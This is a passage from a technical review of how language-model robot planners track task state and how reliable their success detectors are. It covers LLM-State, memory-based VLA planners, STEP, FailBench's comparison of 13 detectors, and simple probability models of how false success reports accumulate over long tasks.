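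Statler's writer starts from the previous state, so a wrong entry survives until something changes it. LLM-State instead has GPT-4 infer the attributes again at each update from the complete list of actions and flags since the start of the task, so an earlier reasoning error does not carry over. However, the model has to reread a growing log each time. Recalculation also doesn't help if a flag is wrong, because the false flag stays in the history. The planner does receive a list of what the robot is holding, which could expose a missed grasp if the list is correct.

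The simulated tests used five virtual houses. On seven hard tasks, each with more than 30 steps and attempted five times, LLM-State succeeded in 27 of 35 runs (77%). GPT-4 succeeded in 3 of 35 (8.6%, though Chen and colleagues report 8.71%) when it received the observations and action history without the state description. An adapted version of Inner Monologue completed none of the hard tasks, but it received only a recent part of its log because the full log would have exceeded the model's input limit.

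The prose summary contributed more than the list of attributes. Removing the summary cut success on the hard tasks from 77% to 14%, while removing the attributes cut it to 65%. This is some evidence that a written state's usefulness does not come mainly from its structure. The summary apparently helped GPT-4 more because it described what had gone wrong.

Chen and colleagues assume a perfect object detector, and in simulation the object lists and flags came directly from the simulator. They also tested one task three times on a real robot, which had to heat food from the fridge and bring it to a sofa. LLM-State succeeded each time, and the two comparison methods never did. The hard part was opening the microwave, which the robot could not do with food in its gripper. The entry "in hand" let GPT-4 connect the failure to the earlier grasp, and the robot put the food on the counter before trying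 again. A human monitor supplied part of the feedback by blocking any command that was impossible or outside the robot's skills and returning a failure.

### Records that change when the picture does

Two systems from 2026 update their state descriptions when new images arrive. Both use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, or a closely related model.

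*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) places a planner above a vision-language-action model. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. At each decision it receives the instruction, the current image and its previous memory, then writes a new memory and a short subtask for the action model. The memory is in the first person, for example "I moved to the radio", followed by what comes next. Details such as an object's colour stay in the memory while the robot needs them. Once the step is done, the planner reduces them to a short statement in the past tense, so the memory doesn't keep growing as a log would.

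The memory should change only when the image shows that the current step is complete. The planner learned this rule from videos of expert demonstrations, for which another model had written the correct memory at each moment, and no separate program enforces it. Xu and colleagues say that their planner can record a failed grasp and order a second attempt, but that doing so more reliably will require demonstrations that include failures.

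They compared the system with π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, and measured the average share of a task's stages completed. In simulation, this share rose from 30.0% to 40.0% for turning on a radio, from 41.7% to 63.9% for sorting one package and from 31.3% to 46.9% for sorting four. On a real robot that moved a block to a plate, it rose from 62.5% to 66.3% over 20 trials, or 11 successful grasps instead of 10.

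This gain may come partly from clearer subtasks rather than the memory, since no test included the planner without its memory. The single-package results support this explanation. Success in the first stage, following the package, rose from 50% to 100%, although there were no completed steps to remember yet. The last three of the six stages, where a record of past steps should matter most, did not improve. The four-package results are better evidence that the memory helps. π0.5 never placed a third package correctly, while the system with memory did so in 37.5% of runs. Xu and colleagues do not give the number of simulated trials.

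*CogWAM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding whether to update the state description from writing it. The description lists completed events and the current subtask. About three times a second, the model examines the camera images and decides whether to keep the description or update it, and it writes new text only when it updates. In a task where a real robot put objects in a bag, the model made about 65 such decisions per run and only 4 updates. Each step took 147 milliseconds on average, within the 333 available, compared with 928 when the description was rewritten every time.

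When Wang and colleagues added this record together with other guidance from a vision-language model, success on simulated long tasks rose from 13.6% to 19.0%. They say the comparison cannot separate the effect of the record from that of the other guidance. They also note as a limitation that the model can add events to the record but never revise them, so if it mistakes a near miss for a grasp, "picked up the pen" stays there for the rest of the run. To make such mistakes rarer, they trained the model with extra images from just before and just after each transition, which look much like the moment of completion but should not trigger an update.

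### STEP's predicted states

*STEP* (Gramopadhye, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a single image and then relies on prediction. An operator begins to build a structure from five wooden blocks with two remote-controlled arms, then hands over to the planner. GPT-4o receives the list of actions so far and one image of the table. It infers which of eight structures the operator is building and writes a JSON state with four entries for each block: what the block rests on, how it is standing or lying, which way its top face is turned, and where it sits on the block below. It then plans the remaining actions and predicts the state after each one.

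Because the format is fixed, a program can measure progress by counting the entries that differ between a predicted state and the finished structure, which gives a distance between 0 and 20. STEP cuts the plan off at the predicted state with the smallest distance and plans again from there. Measuring distance this way would be hard with a free-form summary like LLM-State's, where two differently worded sentences may describe the same state.

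Because no new image arrives after the hand-over, the distance measures progress only if every action works. If a block slipped, the next predicted state would still show it in place, and the distance would shrink. Gramopadhye and colleagues worked out the results of each plan with hand-written rules instead of running it on a robot, so they did not test this.

Even the state taken from the image was often wrong. An average of 2.48 of its 20 entries were incorrect when the structure was 30% complete, and 4.87 were incorrect at 90%, probably because the blocks were closer together and the structure was more complicated. Yet the plans made at 90% ended only 0.91 entries away from the correct structure. This is possible because GPT-4o plans from the list of past actions and the intended structure, without the state or the image. Gramopadhye and colleagues left these out because adding image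 data had made the plans worse.

The reported improvements over a similar planner without a state are 32.8% in executable actions and 14.8% in final error. These relative gains match only the runs that were 30% complete at hand-over, where the share of executable actions rose from 64% to 85% and the final error fell from 5.96 to 5.08. At 90% complete, the share barely changed, from 81% to 82%, while the error fell from 1.41 to 0.91. The accuracy of the starting state made little difference. In half-complete runs, the final error was 3.93 when every entry in that state was right and 4.06 when at least one was wrong. The written state seems to help mainly by ending the plan at a sensible point and by supplying details, such as which way to turn a block, that the evaluation otherwise chose at random.

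The systems differ most in what could reveal that the gripper had closed on nothing:

| System | Trigger for an update | What could reveal a missed grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Statler | The command, or a person's remark | A person's remark |
| L3M+P | A person's remark or a sensor reading | A later remark or reading |
| LLM-State | A failed action, or the end of the planned actions | The failure flag or the list of held objects |
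| Rolling language memory | A new image that shows progress | The next image |
| CogWAM | A new image that shows progress | The next image, but only before the event enters the record |
| STEP | Each planned action, after one image | Nothing |

### Whether a model that sees every image needs a written state

A planner that receives camera images can still benefit from a written state. An image is always up to date and contains far more detail than a few lines of text, but it may not show which steps are done, as with the can and the shut bin. Xu and colleagues give the example of a radio in the gripper, which looks the same before and after the robot has pressed the button. In one simulated run, π0.5 without memory picked up the radio and then began putting it down without turning it on.

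This reply works against a planner that receives only the current image. A planner could instead receive every image since the start of the task, which would include the button press. Xu and colleagues object that the amount of computation then grows with the length of the task, until the robot can no longer react in time. Faster computers will weaken this practical objection.

A model may also have the whole history and still fail to draw the right conclusion from it. GPT-4 completed 3 of 35 hard tasks from the history alone and 27 with LLM-State's description. However, that history was text, and the model dates from 2023. Wang and colleagues mention that other researchers have used GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, to control robots directly. Giving such a model the full video, with and without a written state, would settle whether the written state still helps, but none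 of the work described here includes that experiment.

The argument also shows only that a robot needs some kind of memory. That memory could be numbers that a neural network has learned to extract from earlier images, as in several robots that Xu and colleagues list. Xu and colleagues chose text because engineers can inspect it and because it provides a clear target for training. Statler adds another reason, which is that a person can correct a written state with an ordinary sentence. But text loses any detail that the language model leaves out, and the model has to predict which details will matter later.

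### One description and a belief

All of these systems keep a single description rather than a belief. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) plans with facts that a vision-language model reads from images. Its formulation allows each fact to have a probability, but in practice it sets every probability to 0 or 1 and leaves maintaining a real belief to future work.

When a robot is searching for an object that is not in view, LLM-State's planner guesses where it might be, for example that milk is in the fridge, and the robot looks there. Language models are good at such guesses, but each guess is a single possibility with no probability attached. A language model could instead give a probability for every place, and a Bayes filter could update these probabilities as the robot looks around.

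In an invented example, a language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the sponge being by the sink, 0.3 to it being in the cupboard and 0.1 to it being in the drawer. When the robot looks in the right place, its camera software finds the sponge 80% of the time, and never reports a sponge that isn't there. The robot looks by the sink and then in the cupboard, and finds no sponge.

| Place | At the start | After looking by the sink | After looking in the cupboard |
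|---|---|---|---|
| By the sink | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Cupboard | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Drawer | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The sink is now the most likely place again, so a second look there from a different angle is more useful than a first look in the drawer. If the written state had the entries "not by the sink" and "not in the cupboard", the robot would go to the drawer and have no reason to return to the sink.

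The language model supplies only the first column here. If its guesses are poor, the filter can still correct them as observations come in, unless the model gave the true location a probability of zero. *SYMBOLIZER* does not address this kind of updating, but *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) covers state estimation guided by a language model. Task and motion planning means choosing a robot's steps together with the movements that carry them out.

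A belief is harder to maintain than a description, because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of facts. Twenty true-or-false facts have more than a million combinations. Giving each fact its own probability avoids this but loses the connections between facts. If there is a 70% chance that the arm placed the dirty cyan block on the clean yellow one, dirtying it, then "cyan is on yellow" and "yellow is dirty" each have a probability of 0.7, and either both are true or neither is. A program that treats them as independent would assign a probability of 0.21 to the dirty block resting on a yellow block that is still clean, which cannot happen.

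## How often success reports and scene descriptions are wrong

Systems rely on object lists and success reports to correct their state estimates, whether they keep a single description or a belief. These lists and reports contain errors, and the error rates depend heavily on what the robot was doing and which recordings the researchers used to measure them.

### Missed and invented objects

Huang and colleagues tried two automatic object detectors in the kitchen: MDETR, which they had used on the real table, and ViLD, which also finds objects by name. They ran both on ten typical episodes without first training them on pictures of the kitchen.

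| | ViLD | MDETR |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of listed objects that were there) | 85.7% | 39.6% |
| Recall (share of objects there that were listed) | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 68.2% |

Most of ViLD's errors were missed objects, while most of MDETR's were false detections, meaning objects that were not there. At these rates, with four objects in view, ViLD would list 2.9 of them on average and add one false detection in every two lists. MDETR would list 3.5 of them and add 5.3 false detections per list.

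The accuracy figures look better than this because they also count as correct every absent object that the program left off the list. The three figures are consistent only if about a quarter of the possible objects were in view. In that case, a program that always produced an empty list would have been right about roughly three-quarters of the objects, a higher accuracy than MDETR's.

On the can-and-sponge errand, if the program misses a sponge lying by the sink, the robot could go to search another room. The planner's list is the same whether the sponge is absent or the program missed it. If the program lists a sponge that isn't there, the planner may order the robot to pick it up. Inner Monologue's kitchen robot had some protection against this, because its value function also rated each pick from the camera image, but it had no comparable protection against a missed object. LLM-State never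 removes an object from its description, so a sponge listed by mistake would stay in it for the rest of the task.

These measurements date from 2022, but GPT-4o's errors in the STEP experiments show that newer models also misdescribe scenes. They can also miss or invent whole objects. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which Google DeepMind's earlier robotics model, ER 1.5, was shown a picture of tools. It miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors and reported a wheelbarrow that was not in the picture. Version 1.6 made none of these mistakes. A developer chooses such an example to show an improvement, so it does not show how often either model is wrong.

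### FailBench's 2,197 attempts

*FailBench*, published by three researchers at Metric AI Lab in September 2026, is a much larger test of success reports. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of real robots and 2 of simulated ones. Each attempt has an instruction, a recording and a label of success or failure. The researchers kept each collection's original labels, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any attempt whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

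Earlier tests of this kind each came from a single collection effort, usually with one robot, one camera position and one family of tasks. In most of them, people also produced the failures on purpose, for example by altering a successful trajectory or pairing an unchanged recording with a different instruction. A detector can do well on such a test by learning to recognise the methods used to produce the failures. In FailBench, three-quarters of the failures happened unintentionally while a robot or human operator was trying to do the task.

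The researchers tested 13 detectors. Six were general-purpose vision-language models, two were trained for robot work but not for judging success, and five were trained to detect robot failures. Each received the instruction and the recording, as video if it could process video and as 32 still frames if it could not. Two of the collections contain only start and end images. The mean in the table covers 13 of the collections, because the last one contains only failures and balanced accuracy can't be calculated for it.

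| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | Assembly collection | RoboFAC collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
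| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Even the best detector was wrong on about one in four attempts, and several were no better than guessing. The order of the top two is uncertain. Gemma leads Gemini by 0.76 to 0.74 if all attempts are pooled instead of giving each collection equal weight.

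A detector that judges 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly will still report some failures as successes. About 11% of its success reports are false if the robot succeeds at 70% of its attempts, and about 41% if the robot succeeds at 30%. A detector that judges 90% of successes and 64% of failures correctly also averages 77%, but about 15% of its success reports would be false for the robot that succeeds at 70% of its attempts.

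### Visible motion and physical contact

The lowest scores came from a dataset in which people remotely controlled a robot arm to assemble and take apart small components on a standard test board. Three cameras recorded actions such as aligning, twisting, pushing and releasing parts. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52, and none scored above 0.60. If a detector correctly identified 60% of successes and 60% of failures, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time, 22% of the detector's success reports would be false, compared with 30% for a detector that always reports success.

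*FailBench* contains only 124 of these assembly attempts, so a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04. In a rerun for another experiment, Gemma scored 0.608. The upper limit is therefore approximate, but the scores are clearly far below those on most other collections.

According to the researchers, these outcomes depend on physical contact, which is hard to see. When a robot moves a can from the counter to a table, a detector can check whether the can has disappeared from one part of the image and appeared in another. But whether a peg is fully in its hole, or a gripper's jaws have closed, may show in only a few dozen pixels of an image that covers the whole workspace. The gripper can also block the view, and a camera looking straight down a peg shows little of how far the peg still has to go.

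Contact can be easier to judge once it has a visible effect. In a picture taken as the robot closes its gripper on the sponge, a firm grasp and a near miss may look almost the same. After the arm lifts, the sponge is either in the air or still by the sink. This may be why Gemini and Gemma scored 0.90 and 0.95 on the RoboFAC collection, even though a third of its failures are grasping errors. The rest are errors of position or orientation.

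The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They had no common set of failure types across the 14 collections, so they could not count how many contact failures each detector missed. They based the distinction on attempts they inspected by hand. They also suggest that judging the assembly tasks may require knowledge of that particular board. The size of the decisive region in the image is probably not the only difficulty, since cropping the recordings to that region raised Gemini's assembly score only from 0.57 to 0.59.

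A robot may have evidence of contact besides images. Four of the collections include sound or force measurements, and a peg that stops short might produce a different force from one that slides all the way in. The researchers gave the detectors only images and instructions, so the scores don't show how well a detector would do if it also had sound or force data.

### Why training for failure detection did not help

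All five models trained for failure detection scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. To check whether the training caused this, *FailBench* also tested the general-purpose models these detectors were developed from, using the same prompts and recordings.

Each specialised detector scored lower than the model it came from. For ViFailback, the mean fell from 0.675 to 0.587, for RoboReward from 0.675 to 0.619, and for RoboFAC from 0.555 to 0.514. The differences for Guardian (0.629 to 0.627) and FailSense (0.506 to 0.503) are too small to count as evidence that training made them worse.

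Guardian nearly tied with the original model overall because it scored much higher on two collections and lower on the other 11. Its developers had published those two collections, and on them it scored 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 for the original model. On the other 11, it averaged 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the original. Guardian seems to have learned features of its developers' recordings that were of little use elsewhere. Its scores on the developers' collections were close to the published ones, 0.77 and 0.85, so the way the researchers ran it is unlikely to explain its lower scores on the other 11.

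Poor transfer to unfamiliar recordings cannot fully explain the other results. RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53 on real-robot recordings from its own developers' collection, where its original model scored 0.68. RoboReward-8B only tied with its original model on its own developers' collection, at 0.71. The experiment does not identify what else went wrong.

RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, which seems irreconcilable with a score of 0.53. The two figures turn out to describe almost the same behaviour. FailBench has 30 failures and 30 successes from this collection. RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" for all 30 failures and for 28 of the 30 successes, so its balanced accuracy is

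½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.533

The developers' own test set had 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same behaviour on that set, the plain accuracy would be

(960/1204) × (30/30) + (244/1204) × (2/30) = 0.811

This score is within half a percentage point of the published 80.6%. A program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. If a robot used RoboFAC-7B to detect success, its planner would repeat nearly every grasp that had worked.

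ViFailback's published test set is even less balanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Always answering "failure" would give an accuracy of 89.0%. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B has a published score of 90.0% on that set, only one point higher.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

*FailBench* also examines the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B wrote before some of its wrong answers. When the recording was ambiguous, Gemma tended to report success. In one case, a robot had left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma wrote that the toy might be inside or only at the opening, then reported success without resolving which.

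In another recording, a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. The apple falls from the gripper after about 63 seconds, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. When Gemma checked its answer before reporting success, it described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

A different mistake occurred during an attempt to put grapes in a box. The gripper's jaws never closed. In one of three camera views, the grapes appear to be between the jaws, but the other two show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and accepted the misleading one. Extra cameras therefore help only if the detector compares their views.

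Gemma also classified attempts that only came close to the goal as successes. It counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In other recordings, Gemma reported success even though an upside-down bowl or a knife lying across an opening had made the goal impossible from the start.

These examples show that the errors occur, but not how common they are. The researchers inspected a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, and say that none of these observations is statistically supported. They make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they describe a systematic bias towards success. All the reasoning they read came from Gemma, so the bias may not extend to other models.

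The collection that contains only failures has 30 mistakes staged in a household kitchen. Seven of the 13 detectors missed more than half of them. Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 in the main test and 17 in a rerun, while Gemma caught 22 in the main test. Since the collection has no successes, it can't show whether a detector missed these failures because it tends to answer "success" or because they were hard to see. RoboFAC-7B caught all 30, but it answers "failure" for almost any input. ViFailback-8B also tends to answer "failure" on most of the other collections.

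Gemma's reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right. The researchers conclude that too little reasoning on hard cases did not cause the errors. However, a model may write more about hard cases and still need more reasoning to get them right. Comparing short and long reasoning about the same attempts would test this better.

### A test with models from autumn 2026

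All the robots in *FailBench* are arms with two-jaw grippers working on a table, unlike SayCan's robot, which drove around a kitchen. The 13 detectors don't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, and one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The scores may therefore understate what a robot could achieve with a current model.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models. Josef Chen, an independent researcher and not the Chen of *LLM-State*, made a success detector called RoboJev-27B by training an existing vision-language model on 52,598 recorded robot attempts. The detector receives the instruction, ten frames spread over the attempt and the last frame from any extra cameras, and outputs a probability of success. Chen compared it with the original model, without this training, and with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, three commercial models that had already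 labelled some of the detector's training data.

RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 0.952 on 268 attempts by a type of robot arm included in its training, compared with 0.933 for Astra and 0.881 for the original model. Astra received only four frames from one camera, and the difference between its score and RoboJev's could be due to chance. On 80 attempts at two tasks not included in RoboJev's robot training, Astra and Sol both scored 0.963 and RoboJev scored 0.925.

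If a robot succeeds 70% of the time and a detector correctly judges 93% of successes and 93% of failures, about 3% of the detector's success reports are false. With the best average accuracy in FailBench, the share of false success reports was 11%.

These 268 attempts come from ArmnetBench, a collection that FailBench also uses. On FailBench's selection from it, the best of the 13 detectors scored only 0.78. Newer models may account for much of the difference, but the two studies also selected different attempts. FailBench took attempts by only one robot-control model, π0.5, because it had succeeded most often, while Chen included seven. If the weaker models failed more obviously, Chen's attempts would have been easier to judge.

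RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell sharply, to 0.782, on 459 attempts from labs and robots that were absent from its robot training, while the original model scored 0.794. Training had improved the score by seven points on the familiar robot but had no clear effect elsewhere, much as with Guardian.

Chen also compared the models by how often each gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing scores 0.50. In the unfamiliar labs, RoboJev scored 0.890 and Astra about 0.862. Astra may have scored lower because it received fewer frames, but the result suggests that we can't expect a strong new model to judge every robot as well as it judged the familiar arm. RoboJev's score fell to 0.776 when it received only the final frame. Some outcomes evidently depend on what happened earlier, as with the empty gripper and the shut bin.

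A Bayes filter could in principle use RoboJev's probabilities, since it requires an estimate of how reliable each report is. The probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and about 15 in the unfamiliar labs, so Chen warns against treating them as accurate in those labs.

All these scores may be optimistic. Chen looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, which may have influenced his choices. He also tested the models on videos from 200 public datasets. One person labelled these videos and found 65 of the 200 too ambiguous to call. Chen excluded those, and on the rest RoboJev was right 93.3% of the time, Opus 94.1%, and Astra and Sol 92.6%. FailBench likewise excluded partial or doubtful successes from several collections. A working robot can't exclude such cases, and a detector limited to "success" or "failure"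 has to give the planner one of the two.

### What Google DeepMind measures

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") plan a robot's steps and judge their results, while another model controls the movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) treats success detection as a yes-or-no question about images and an instruction, as FailBench does, but scores it in two ways. The offline score gives the model unlimited time to answer. The real-time score accounts for the model's delay, since an answer that was right for an earlier image may be wrong by the time it arrives. FailBench has no real-time score because it uses recordings of finished attempts.

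Graesser and Xu say that ER 1.6, released in April 2026, is significantly better at success detection than ER 1.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison with Gemini 3 Flash is notable because that model later came first in FailBench. But they used the company's own tests and reported a success rate without saying what share of the examples were failures. They also used different examples for the single-camera and multi-camera tests, so those two scores don't show whether extra views help.

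The latest model is ER 2, from July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it judges success from video instead of separate pictures, which should help it catch slips and spills while a skill is still running. They also say it detects success more accurately than the other models they tested. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for ER 2 refers readers to this announcement for results.

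The two figures that Hansen and Xu emphasise don't measure success detection. One is 57.4% accuracy at sorting video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. Guessing would score 20% if the levels were equally common. An estimate of 55% for a task that is 65% complete is marked wrong, although neither value would lead a planner to treat the task as finished. The 57.4% therefore can't be compared with a score for success detection.

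The other figure is 91.3%, for finding when an event happens, such as the moment the robot should stop pouring coffee. The model's answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. This is useful for deciding when to start the next skill, but the task seems to assume that the event occurs in the video. If the gripper has missed the sponge, the detector has to recognise that no grasp happened.

Google DeepMind says without qualification on its product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that the model identifies when a task is complete and when to try again. An independent run of ER 2 on FailBench's recordings would test that claim and produce a score to compare with those of the other 13 detectors.

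## How wrong reports add up over a long task

A false report can do more damage when many steps follow it. Huang and colleagues point out that a false failure report usually wastes a little time on a retry, while a false success report hides part of the state, which does no harm until a later step depends on that part or the robot declares the task done.

For some skills, a false report of failure does more harm than a false report of success, because the robot repeats an action that already worked. If the robot has filled a glass and the detector reports a failure, a second pour makes the glass overflow. Pressing a radio's power button a second time turns the radio off. If the detector wrongly reports that a glass is full, the glass can still be filled once somebody notices.

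### Ten steps with three detectors

A small model shows how the two error rates affect a whole task. Its numbers are illustrations and do not come from a robot.

Suppose each attempt at a skill succeeds with probability p. The detector reports success after a share a of failed attempts, and failure after a share b of successful ones. The robot repeats each skill until the detector reports success, then starts the next. An attempt can therefore end a step in two ways. Either the skill works and the detector accepts it, with probability p(1 − b), or the skill fails and the detector accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)a. After any other outcome, the robot tries again. The probability that an accepted step is truly done is

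q = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

This formula is the Bayes filter's correction step for a success report. If a task needs all n of its steps, the chance that they are all truly done is qⁿ. The average number of attempts per step is 1 divided by the formula's denominator.

The table uses p = 0.8, ten steps and three hypothetical detectors. Each has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the best mean score in *FailBench*, but they divide their errors differently.

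| Detector | False success rate a | False failure rate b | q | All ten steps done | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 39% | 1.26 |
| Even | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 49% | 1.51 |
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 68% | 1.88 |

With no detector and no retries, the robot would complete all ten steps in 11% of tasks, so even the lenient detector is much better than none. But the record shows ten reported successes after every run, whether or not the robot completed all the steps.

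The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / a

Halving a doubles the odds that an accepted step is done. Raising b from 0.10 to 0.36 reduces those odds by only 29%, because they are proportional to 1 − b. The strict detector therefore does best here, although it needs about 50% more attempts than the lenient one. With b at 0.23, the robot would need a false success rate of about 3% to complete 90% of ten-step tasks.

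Better skills also help. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the lenient detector's 39% becomes 81%, which is more than the strict detector achieves with the weaker skills. But one hard step can undo much of this gain. If one of the ten steps is a grasp that works only 30% of the time, almost half of the grasps the lenient detector accepts have failed, and with the other skills at 0.8, the 39% falls to 22%.

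The model assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the detector's errors are independent of one another. It also assumes that failed attempts and needless retries do no harm, that the robot never runs out of time, and that nothing that happens later undoes a finished step or reveals an unfinished one.

### Measured rates to set beside the model

Some real detectors have error rates close to those of the even detector. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a scripted detector that judged from a sock's shape and area whether a robot had folded it. Its false success and false failure rates were both around 20%. In the model, a robot using such a detector would complete about 55% of ten-step tasks. The researchers tried to train a better detector and also used tasks whose outcomes are easier to check, such as hanging an object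 on a hook. They checked the detections on those tasks by hand and found error rates close to zero.

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured 1 − q directly, as the share of reported successes that were failures. A simulated two-armed robot followed a fixed program to pass a cube from one arm to the other or to insert a peg. Bedi varied the friction and slightly shifted and turned the objects so that some attempts missed. A simple check based on the arms' own joint readings reported which attempts had succeeded, and the simulator supplied the true outcomes. Of 500 reported successes for each task, 238 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 peg insertions (31.8%) had failed.

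If every step of a ten-step task were as unreliable as the peg insertion, the robot would actually finish about 2% of its tasks. But Bedi chose the disturbances to produce failures, so these shares do not measure how often a working robot's reports are false. They do show that a simple check can leave q far below the values in the table.

The gap between steps and whole tasks has also been measured. Statler got 88% of its pick-and-place steps right but only 50% of its episodes, although those errors came from the language model and not from a detector.

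### When a needless retry ruins the step

The strict detector's advantage depends on harmless retries. Suppose instead that the skill is pouring, and that a second pour after a successful first one ruins the step. An attempt that fails without spilling anything can still be repeated. The step now goes wrong if the detector accepts a failure or rejects a success, and the robot gets another chance only after a failure that the detector recognises. The probability of a good result becomes

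p(1 − b) / [p + (1 − p)a]

With p still at 0.8, this gives 0.83 for the lenient detector, 0.73 for the even one and 0.62 for the strict one, which reverses the earlier order.

Which detector works better over a whole task depends on how many steps like pouring it contains. With one pour and nine ordinary steps, the strict detector still completes more tasks, 44% compared with 35% for the lenient one. With two pours, the lenient detector is slightly ahead, at 32% compared with 29%. An engineer who can set a detector's threshold would therefore do better to set it separately for each skill, making it strict for a grasp and more lenient for a pour.

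### When later steps expose the error

In the first model, a false entry stays in the record permanently. In practice, the robot may discover the error when it sees the can on the counter again or finds that its gripper is empty. A second small model allows for this.

Suppose a correct record becomes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one is found and put right with probability r. If x is the chance that the record is wrong now, the chance after the next step is

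x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e

The value of x stops changing at e/(e + r), when as many records go wrong as are corrected. For the lenient detector, e is 1 − q, or about 0.091. The table gives the chance that the record is wrong.

| Steps taken | Errors never found (r = 0) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 21% |
| 10 | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| 20 | 85% | 47% | 23% |

Without correction, the record will almost certainly become wrong eventually. If there is a modest chance, r, that an error is found and corrected at each step, the probability that the record is wrong levels off, and further steps do not make it less reliable. An r of 0.3 is a modest requirement, since errors would still last more than three steps on average.

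This model treats the whole record as right or wrong and assumes that a robot that finds one false entry corrects them all. If the robot has to find each false entry separately, the figure after ten steps is about 26% instead of 23%, so the choice of assumption makes little difference at these rates.

Inner Monologue's tests on a simulated table offer a rough parallel. Success reports covered only the last action, while a list of completed goals also showed when an object placed earlier was no longer in place. Across the eight tasks, the robot completed 43% of runs with success reports and 51% with the list. The completion rate was higher with the list on every task, and it rose from 10% to 26% on stacking all the blocks.

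Huang and colleagues let the planner write down its reasoning only in the version with the list, which may account for some of the gain. Both versions used true positions, so the list mostly revealed blocks that had moved later rather than false success reports. The result supports rechecking old entries but gives no estimate of r.

### Errors that repeat

In both models, each judgement is independent of earlier ones, but a detector that accepted a near miss once may well accept it again from the same camera angle.

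*FailBench* shows that such errors can be far from independent, even between different models. Of all the attempts that either Gemini 3 Flash or Gemma-4-31B misjudged, both misjudged 27%. If their errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rates, the overlap would be about 14%. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone and about 0.82 if their errors had been independent. A single model that judges images from the same camera twice probably repeats its own errors more often than two different models make the same ones.

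A second check can help more if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. Bedi trained two more detectors to find the false successes that the joint-reading check had missed. In the peg task, a detector that again used only joint data caught 65% of them, while one that used the final camera image caught 94%. If the robot accepted only attempts that passed both the original check and the new one, the share of false successes would fall from 32% to about 17% with the joint data and to about 3% with the image. Bedi warns that even the 65% is optimistic, because it depends on tiny differences in joint speed that sensor noise would hide on a real robot. The image detector's task was also easy, because it learned from the same simulated scene and found the object by its colour.

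Repeating a false success report hardly affects the first model, because a single report is enough to end the step. Repetition matters for later correction. Suppose the robot's camera can never reveal half of the errors and reveals each of the others with probability 0.6 per step. The average probability of revealing an error is still 0.3, but the chance of a wrong record is about 42% after ten steps and 63% after twenty, instead of levelling off at 23%.

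Repeated false failure reports worsen the first model's results more. Suppose the strict detector's 36% means that it rejects every success on 36% of steps, perhaps because the arm blocks the view, rather than rejecting successes at random. On those steps, the robot moves on only when an attempt fails and the detector wrongly accepts it. The arithmetic is then the same as for pouring, and the chance that a step gets done drops from 0.96 to 0.62. The robot would also need 50 attempts on average to get past such a step, so it would be more likely to run out of time.

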